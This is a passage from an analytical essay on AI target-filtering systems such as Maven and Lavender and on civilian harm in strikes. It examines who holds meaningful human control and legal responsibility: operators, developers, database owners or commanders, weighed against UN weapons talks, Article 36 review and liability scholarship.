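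But the rules for strikes changed as well. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants (The Intercept, 2020). Officials lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes. An article in The Intercept (2025) linked a tripling of attacks in Somalia to the relaxed targeting principles and did not mention Maven. Because the rules changed about nine months before Maven arrived, the first period mixes strict and loose rules, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the software from that of the rules.

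The numbers are also small. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the risk per strike had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide between the two rates about a quarter of the time. No one outside the US government knows which of the 153 strikes Maven contributed to, because that information is classified.

Attribution adds further uncertainty. According to an analysis on Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, Airwars' broad criteria help reveal covert US strikes but could lead it to blame the United States for other forces' attacks. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page from 2025, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the main collector of the data seems to have changed during the study's second period.

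The same page puts civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007 at 91 to 167. The study's minimum for only four of those years is 104, above the lower estimate for the whole campaign. The study counts "alleged" strikes, so it probably includes incidents with weaker evidence of US involvement, unless Airwars has since revised its records.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that early Maven reduced harm, and the data support no stronger conclusion. They don't show that Maven increased harm, and enough damage from the looser rules could have masked a protective effect. The data may also be a poor guide to current software. Bot Mutiny cites Manson's report that Maven's first models correctly detected fewer than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes fewer than 10%, though these figures are not specific to Somalia.

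The change in the rules may matter more than the software to the claim that operator review is enough. A requirement of near certainty determines how sure a reviewer must be before approving a strike. Removing it could change which attacks went ahead even if the same people looked at the same screens with the same care. How well operator review protects civilians depends on the standard operators apply, which senior officials set.

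### Reviewed attacks that harmed civilians

Shabibi also describes an attack near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019, during the US raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, later told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

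A commander gave the order at Barisha, so the settings did not cause the attack by themselves. But the attack probably would not have happened without Maven's detection, because the observers had missed the vehicle. If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly found a vehicle, and the error was deciding that the people inside it were lawful targets. The commander had little opportunity to investigate their status during the raid.

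Moore said people had double-checked Maven's recommendations for the US strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Those strikes harmed at least one civilian. The Pentagon later admitted one casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. His case doesn't show that the review failed, because an attack on a lawful target can harm someone nearby without breaking the law. To find out whether the review had worked, an investigator would need to know what the reviewers saw, what they rejected and how much civilian harm they expected.

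### What the treaty talks cover

The UN talks on autonomous weapons also give the operator's selection of targets an important role. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 states parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Sari traces the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system through successive drafts. In the draft of 5 June 2026, such a system combines weapons with other components and can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operating it. The draft excludes a system if the people who plan, decide upon or carry out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets".

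A target-filtering system with operator review is therefore outside the June definition. It doesn't engage targets, and a person determines the target before anyone attacks it. Bot Mutiny reports that the study in The Intercept reached the same conclusion about Maven in November. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) likewise warns against automatically treating Lavender and the Gospel as autonomous weapons.

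The August 2024 draft definition included systems that could identify, select and engage a target "or support the accomplishment of these tasks". A state could have argued that this phrase covered filters, since a filter supports the identification of targets. The November 2024 draft no longer contained that phrase.

The exclusion raises the question of what it takes to "determine" a target. An officer who spends half an hour comparing a truck with other intelligence has clearly determined a target, but it is less clear that an officer who approves every man on a list after 20 seconds has. If any approval counts, a state could take an autonomous weapon outside the rules by adding an approve button. If only a real judgement counts, inspectors could not classify a system by looking at the equipment, because its classification would depend on what the operators do. The change in wording from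 "chooses" to "determines" between March and June 2026 doesn't settle which approvals count.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, Prompt Media reports. The report contained elements for a possible agreement but left its legal status open, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with these elements. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

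About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom. The convention works by consensus, so a few states were able to block a mandate to negotiate. Early on 21 November, the conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (A News, 2026, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

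This outcome does little to support the claim that operator review is enough. States were defining weapons that attack without a person's approval, so they could leave out systems with operator review without deciding that such review works. If the expert group keeps the June exclusion, even a binding treaty would not regulate the data sources, classes or thresholds of a system like Maven. The main international rule for such a system would still be the duty to verify targets under Article 57, which applies to the people who plan or decide on each attack.

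## Whether designers can exercise the control that operators lose

The duty to verify targets doesn't reach most developers and database owners, although their choices affect every list that an operator reviews. A defender of the relocation claim could say that real judgement has moved to people whom the law doesn't address, but developers and database owners can make a difference to an attack without controlling it.

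The developer who set the default threshold at 0.80 influenced what happened to the truck that scored 0.83, but would have picked the same number whether the truck was carrying shells or flour. Controlling the attack requires being able to act differently in those two cases. An analyst who calls a nearby unit and asks about the load can do this. An analyst who approves every truck on the list would approve this one whatever it carried, and so has no more control than the developer.

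Control can pass to a designer only if the designer knows something about the particular attack and can act on that knowledge in time.

### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied a similar problem in companies, where the person entitled to decide often isn't the one who effectively does. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". A company's top executives, for example, have formal authority over its divisions but often rubber-stamp the divisions' projects.

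In their model, a boss and a subordinate consider several possible projects. The boss finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. A boss who knows picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate knows, she accepts his recommendation, because overruling him blindly could leave her with something much worse. If neither knows, no project goes ahead. The boss's best project earns her B, and the subordinate's favourite earns her αB on average, where α measures how far their interests agree. Before the cost of her own investigation, she can expect:

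EB + (1 − E)eαB

The second term covers cases in which the subordinate has real authority. The boss could still overrule him, but she lacks the information to know when she should.

The model also predicts how hard the boss will investigate. Her gain from being informed is (1 − αe)B. If αe is 0.5, she gains half of B by finding out for herself, but only a tenth if it is 0.9. A boss with a good subordinate therefore checks less, which is sensible from her point of view. The same reasoning may partly explain why people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently accurate. But B includes only what the boss gains or loses. If an army counts its own gains and ignores the truck driver's family, the amount of checking that suits the army will be too low for the people on the list.

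Subordinates also gain real authority when the boss supervises too many people or has to decide urgently. Aghion and Tirole give the example of an outside examiner who first sees a thesis when it is finished, and by then has little choice but to accept it. An operator who first learns of a target from a finished list, with a strike due soon, is in much the same position.

When software filters the target list, only real authority could move to its designers. Formal authority stays where it was, because the operator can still reject an item and the approving officer can still refuse the strike. Suppose the analyst has time to investigate ten of the 40 listed trucks and approves the other 30 unexamined. In the model, real authority over those 30 would go to a subordinate who had examined them and knew more than the analyst, such as a scout who had watched them. The developer has never seen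 the trucks, and the software isn't a person who could exercise judgement.

In the model, nothing happens when neither boss nor subordinate knows anything. A filter also removes this safeguard, because it goes on listing trucks even if no person has learned anything about them. To show that judgement has moved to designers, one must show both that operators rubber-stamp the lists and that someone upstream has the information the operators lack.

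Designers may also withhold useful information. Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate whose aims differ strongly from his boss's has a reason to withhold information that would help her investigate, because she overrules him more often when she is better informed. By analogy, a contractor that wants armed forces to rely on its software may be slow to volunteer how often the software raises false alarms in bad weather. The analogy suggests a possible incentive but doesn't show that any contractor has acted on it.

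### Tracking human reasons

Designers could also exercise control through the software itself, if they built their judgement into it well enough. The best-known account of how this might work is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this process to include machines, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

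They call the first condition tracking. A system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or the relevant facts changed. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. On his theory, someone who knows that children are near a target would believe it if the children were there and would not believe it otherwise.

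A system can pass ordinary tests without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It made no errors, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A truck classifier could go wrong in the same way if most of the military trucks in its training images stood beside barracks. It might then classify a bread van delivering to a base as a military truck and miss a truck full of shells in a farmyard.

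The reasons that a system tracks can belong to designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers instead of the operator. They can also be bad reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war is under meaningful human control if a commander knowingly uses it to carry out an unlawful attack, because it does what the commander wants.

If B.'s account of Lavender is right, officers lowered the threshold because they wanted more targets and accepted more errors, so the longer lists were responsive to their reasons. Lavender could then have met the tracking condition while listing people whom nobody could lawfully attack. Showing that a person controls a system therefore does not show that the person uses it lawfully.

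Tracking is the harder condition for developers to meet. A developer may want the system to list the vehicles that serve the enemy's forces. But once the enemy starts carrying shells in bread vans, the list no longer reflects the developer's reasons, and the developer may not find out for months.

### Tracing behaviour to a person

The second condition is tracing. It comes from cases in which people are responsible for something they could no longer control when it happened. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is still responsible for it, because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive.

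Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person involved in designing or using a machine to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

A designer can meet this condition because it doesn't require the person to be present at the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a pilot whose aircraft has a collision-avoidance system. The pilot should check beforehand that the system will allow him to do his duty, but he has to trust engineers, inspectors and mechanics whose work he can't repeat. If the system then leaves him unable to avoid an accident, through no fault of his own, responsibility may trace back to the designers. They also owe him a system whose workings he can investigate without undue difficulty.

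To meet the tracing condition for a target-filtering system, a designer would need to know at least:

- whom or what the training labels for each class include;
- how often the system errs in the place where the military uses it, and with the people who live there;
- how old the records are that it draws on;
- how long operators spend on an item and whether they consult anything outside the system;
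- what usually happens to an item after approval.

A developer at a software company who knows what the training labels include may know nothing about how operators work, and a staff officer in the targeting cell who knows exactly how hurried the operators are may never have seen a training label.

The same division appears in an ordinary hiring example in Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), *Meaningful human control*. Job applicants record video interviews, and software scores them by facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice. Developers trained the software on interviews with current employees and on those employees' annual evaluations. The employer sets the pass mark and receives a list of the applicants who reached it, with no explanation of how the software scored them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that a person's responsibility should match both their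 ability and their authority to control the system. The employer has the authority to change the pass mark but does not understand the system well enough to judge what a change would do.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe how tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Programmers know the machine's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, because they expect commanders to make the moral decisions. Commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine, so no one both understands it and feels responsible for its use. The reports on Minab describe a similar situation, in which Palantir disclaimed responsibility for flaws in the data while some of Centcom's staff expected its software to flag them.

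A designer could meet the tracing condition without having judged any individual attack. Suppose a developer knows that one in 20 listed trucks will be civilian, expects some of those trucks to get through the review, and accepts the blame. The system's behaviour then traces back to someone who understands it, even though nobody has asked what a given truck is carrying.

Whether that counts as meaningful human control depends on the definition. An early contributor to the phrase described it as "a set of processes and rules, rather than physical control over weapons systems", according to the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* By that definition, the developer's acceptance of responsibility would be a large part of control. But Article 36 asked for control over individual attacks, which a general understanding of error rates doesn't provide.

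### What each group can know and stop

Sharkey's five conditions for control of an attack are awareness of the target area, alertness to changes, active mental involvement, time to deliberate and a way to abort. They are a stricter test than tracing, and the three groups of designers meet them to very different degrees.

| Condition | Developers | Database owners | Configuring commanders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
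| Awareness of the target area | No | Only as it was when someone last checked the record | Possible |
| Alertness to changes | No | Only if they keep checking the site | Possible, with current images or a live feed |
| Active mental part in the attack | No | No | Yes, if they examine the target |
| Time to deliberate about the target | They have time, but no particular target to consider | They can consider the site, but not the planned attack | Depends on the number of targets |
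| A way to abort the attack | No, though they may withdraw the whole model | They can correct a record before it produces a target | Yes, if they have authority over the strike |

Developers cannot exercise the control that operators lose, because they usually don't know that an attack is happening. The research institute GIGA notes that manufacturers may have no connection to the context in which armed forces use their products. An engineer who works inside a headquarters may know more, but lacks the authority to halt a strike and can only warn someone who has it.

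Developers can change the system for later attacks. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) describes designers and regulators as distant agents who exert control by updating a system. He criticises the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik's framework for autonomous weapons, *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, for concentrating on the operator when many other people influence the weapon. This is a fair criticism, but updates work slowly. If a model misclassifies bread vans as military trucks in March and the developer corrects it in May, the correction protects only the vans it encounters after that.

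A database owner may know one site very well and, unlike a developer, can protect it by correcting a single record. But to control the attack at Minab, the DIA would have needed to know that a strike was coming and to have the power to delay it. An army could arrange this by requiring the database owner to confirm every record shortly before a strike, which would make the owner one of the reviewers.

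A commander who sets a threshold in theatre is the only designer who may both know about the particular attack and be able to stop it. The lawyer Mark Roorda argues that commanders keep enough control even over autonomous weapons if they follow NATO's targeting procedure before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that following a procedure doesn't ensure that commanders understand the machine. They cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal, who listed what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that particular battlespace, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators have been trained.

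A commander doesn't meet all five conditions just by setting the threshold, which gives only rough control over how long the list is and how many errors it contains. If an officer sets the threshold at 0.80 in the morning and examines each listed truck in the afternoon, the examination is what gives the officer control over the attacks.

The distinction between setting a threshold and choosing targets becomes less clear when few objects are involved. If lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 adds three trucks that the officer has already looked at and wants on the list, the change is hardly different from choosing those three targets. But if it adds 3,000 people whom the officer has never heard of, it is a policy on acceptable rates of error. The officer carries a heavy responsibility for that policy but has not judged any of the 3,000.

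Lena Trabucco, writing for Just Security, describes human control as a series of judgements that developers, commanders and operators make throughout a system's life. This describes the process well and gives each group something to answer for. But the judgements concern different things. The developer judges whether images of trucks are labelled correctly, and the commander judges whether a 1% false-alarm rate is tolerable. Both can be right, and a family's truck can still be on the target list. Someone has to look at that particular truck, and if the operator doesn't, no one in the series has made a judgement about it.

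### Cummings's case for certification

Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy pilot who studied the Patriot and Tomahawk interfaces, thinks defenders of human control ask the wrong people to provide it. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, she calls meaningful human control "illusory" and proposes replacing it with "meaningful human certification".

Cummings bases her argument on how badly people perform under pressure. In April 1994, American F-15 pilots patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar plane had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the F-15s didn't know this. One government investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident. Cummings concludes that putting people in such a position, with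 too much information and too little time, is very far from meaningful human control.

Cummings would put human judgement earlier, in two layers. In the strategic layer, a senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate and under what conditions it remains so. In the design layer, testers certify that an autonomous weapon can identify and engage such targets better than people could in similar circumstances. Both manufacturers and armed forces would have to prove this by international standards that don't exist yet. She also wants to end the policy under which, she says, the United States indemnifies weapons manufacturers against battlefield accidents.

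Cummings writes about autonomous weapons, but certification would also suit some parts of a target-filtering system. An operator who sees a list of 40 trucks can't tell the false-alarm rate from it, but a tester with thousands of labelled examples can estimate the rate and could certify it for a given class, threshold and type of terrain. Whoever signed the certificate would have much of the understanding that tracing requires. If the manufacturer also had to pay for undisclosed faults, it would have a good reason to find them.

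Cummings admits that nobody has solved the problem of certifying autonomous systems, for civilian or military use. Engineers can't predict when a vision model will misidentify something. She shows that an algorithm may fail to recognise a school bus or a fire engine lying on its side, and overturned vehicles are common in war. Vision models have improved a great deal since her article appeared in 2019, but a better model still needs testing in conditions like those where it will be used.

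Measuring a filter's error rate takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that a filter wrongly lists fewer than one civilian truck in 1,000, testers would need to run it on about 3,000 civilian trucks without a single false alarm (1 − 0.999^3,000 is 0.95). They could reuse the recorded scores to work out the error rate at another threshold. But they couldn't assume that a result from a desert in summer would hold in a city in winter, or after people had changed their habits because of the war.

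Requiring a filter to be better than people also protects civilians less than it sounds, because the standard limits the rate of mistakes and not their number. Suppose analysts wrongly mark 2% of the civilian trucks they look at, and a filter wrongly marks 1%, so it meets the standard. If the analysts had time to look at 1,000 civilian trucks, they marked 20 of them. If the filter searches 50,000, it marks 500. Unless the review improves, far more civilian trucks will come under attack after the filter is certified.

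The most serious difficulty is that a certified weapon can precisely hit the wrong target. Cummings uses the Tomahawk as an example of a weapon that already meets the standard for static, well-mapped targets. The Tomahawks that hit a school at Minab also met that standard. In her scheme, the error belongs to the strategic layer, where people certified the school as a military site.

Her own example of such an error is the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, where the intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. She attributes the mistake partly to faulty maps and a review that failed to catch it, but says the line of accountability was quite clear. The line is much less clear to outsiders in the case of Minab, where several groups contributed to the error.

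Certification could settle much of what developers should be accountable for, but the strategic layer would still depend on the same records and reviewers. Cummings herself says human control is currently necessary for targets that move or appear suddenly, because the technology is too unreliable to replace it.

### Weapons review

States could use an existing legal procedure to examine the settings before anyone uses them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

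Lawyers conducting a weapons review of a target-filtering system could ask questions that no operator has time for. They could check whether the class "militant" includes civil defence workers, and refuse to approve it until the developers remove them. They could require the software to show the date of every record. They could also approve a class only above a certain threshold and only in certain places, so that an officer who wanted to use a lower threshold would need a new review.

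It is less certain whether a review is required. A state could argue that software such as Maven isn't a weapon, although the phrase "means or method of warfare" is broader. The ICRC's recommendation covers decision-support systems that form part of a weapon or its expected use, so it is debatable whether it covers a system that only produces a list.

Reviewers examine a system before it is used, so later threshold changes like those B. described would escape review unless the approval sets limits and the software or a superior enforces them. A review also cannot establish whether any one of many thousands of records has since gone out of date.

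A weapons review makes the state answerable for its choice of system but doesn't identify which person should answer for a particular threshold. States rarely publish their reviews, so outsiders usually can't tell whether anyone asked about the threshold.

### Criminal liability for developers

Some developers could be guilty of a crime without going near a battlefield. An engineer who deliberately labelled doctors as militants so that an army would kill them would be a clear example. Most developers have no such intent, and the law on war crimes is hard to apply to them.

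In *Mind the Gap*, McFarland and McCormack (2014) asked whether developers of autonomous weapons could be liable for war crimes, and which forms of criminal responsibility might apply. Existing law presents several obstacles. A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, but a developer may finish work years before the conflict begins. Under the Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, a person who assists a crime is liable only if they act for the purpose of facilitating it. A developer who sets a default threshold of 0.80 because it gave the best test results has no such purpose.

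Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute, examines this question for autonomous weapons and self-driving cars in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024). As the title suggests, responsibility depends partly on how much control programmers had. In *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), she defines the accountability gap as the difficulty of holding individuals criminally responsible when they have little or no control over a weapon. A developer who couldn't have known about the bread van is a plausible example of such an individual.

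Bo doesn't think prosecuting more programmers is always the right response. In the Asser Institute's *In or out of control?*, she calls criminal responsibility a "last resort" and warns that too much emphasis on it could obstruct technology that might reduce casualties. Civil liability, product liability, state responsibility and, in some legal systems, corporate criminal responsibility may often be more suitable. Product liability would have little effect on an indemnified manufacturer, though, so Cummings's proposal to end the indemnity is more important than it may first appear.

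Commanders who configure a system are easier to prosecute than its developers. According to the Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime*, a prosecutor must show that a person launched an unlawful attack with some form of intent or knowledge. An officer who lowers a threshold after learning that this adds civil defence workers to the list knows far more than a developer does. The officer could still say he didn't know that any particular man was a civilian, and that he expected analysts to check. It is a hard legal question how far knowing an error rate can substitute for knowing about a particular person. Commanders who never ask for the rate may find it easier to deny knowledge.

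Crootof (2016) argues in *War Torts* that existing international law will leave no individual criminally liable for some terrible outcomes, such as an autonomous weapon destroying a village when nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. She proposes that the state should be liable for such harm, much as a company pays for an accident even if nobody committed a crime. This would suit a target-filtering system, because a victim wouldn't have to find out whether the fault lay in a label, a record or a threshold. But a state can pay compensation every year without changing its labels, records or thresholds, unless the cost or the publicity is high enough.

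### Elish on who takes the blame

If the law can't reach the developers, blame may stay with the person nearest to the attack. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, an operator who had little control over what happened absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation around it.

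One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. She argues that automation had also left pilots with less practice in the skills they needed.

Operators of a target-filtering system are likely to receive the same treatment, because their names are on the approvals, while the person who defined the class two years earlier may be hard to identify. Elish's argument therefore weakens one step of the sufficiency claim. Even if the people who approve an attack remain legally responsible for it, that doesn't show that they had control, because their responsibility may be misplaced.

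Minab doesn't fit her argument well so far. No one has publicly put the main blame on a junior operator, and the UN mission and CNN's sources pointed to the United States and its senior commanders. That may be because the failure was so large that investigators and journalists looked at the whole process. A wrong strike on one truck would get much less attention, and an army could close the case by finding that the analyst had clicked too quickly.

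### A credit score as a decision

A European case offers a comparison, because the judges looked beyond the party that made the final decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

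The court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under EU data protection law if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the agency wouldn't have to explain a decision it hadn't taken.

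The ruling doesn't govern targeting, but its test closely fits a filtered list. According to B., officers drew on Lavender's score so strongly that they almost never rejected a man above the threshold. By analogy, the score would then count as a decision about him, and the people who produced it would owe an explanation even though an officer gave the final approval. If the IDF's account is right, the score would be only one piece of information.

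The comparison supports the relocation claim less than it seems to. The court placed duties on SCHUFA because its score largely settled the outcome. It didn't find that anyone at SCHUFA had personally judged the applicant, and probably nobody had. The lender decided what score was good enough, as the officers did when they set Lavender's threshold. The law can hold an agency responsible for a decision that no person there consciously made, and a state could do the same to the owners of a targeting database or the developers of a model. But a rejected borrower can ask for an explanation and contest the result, while a man on a target list won't normally know that he has a score.
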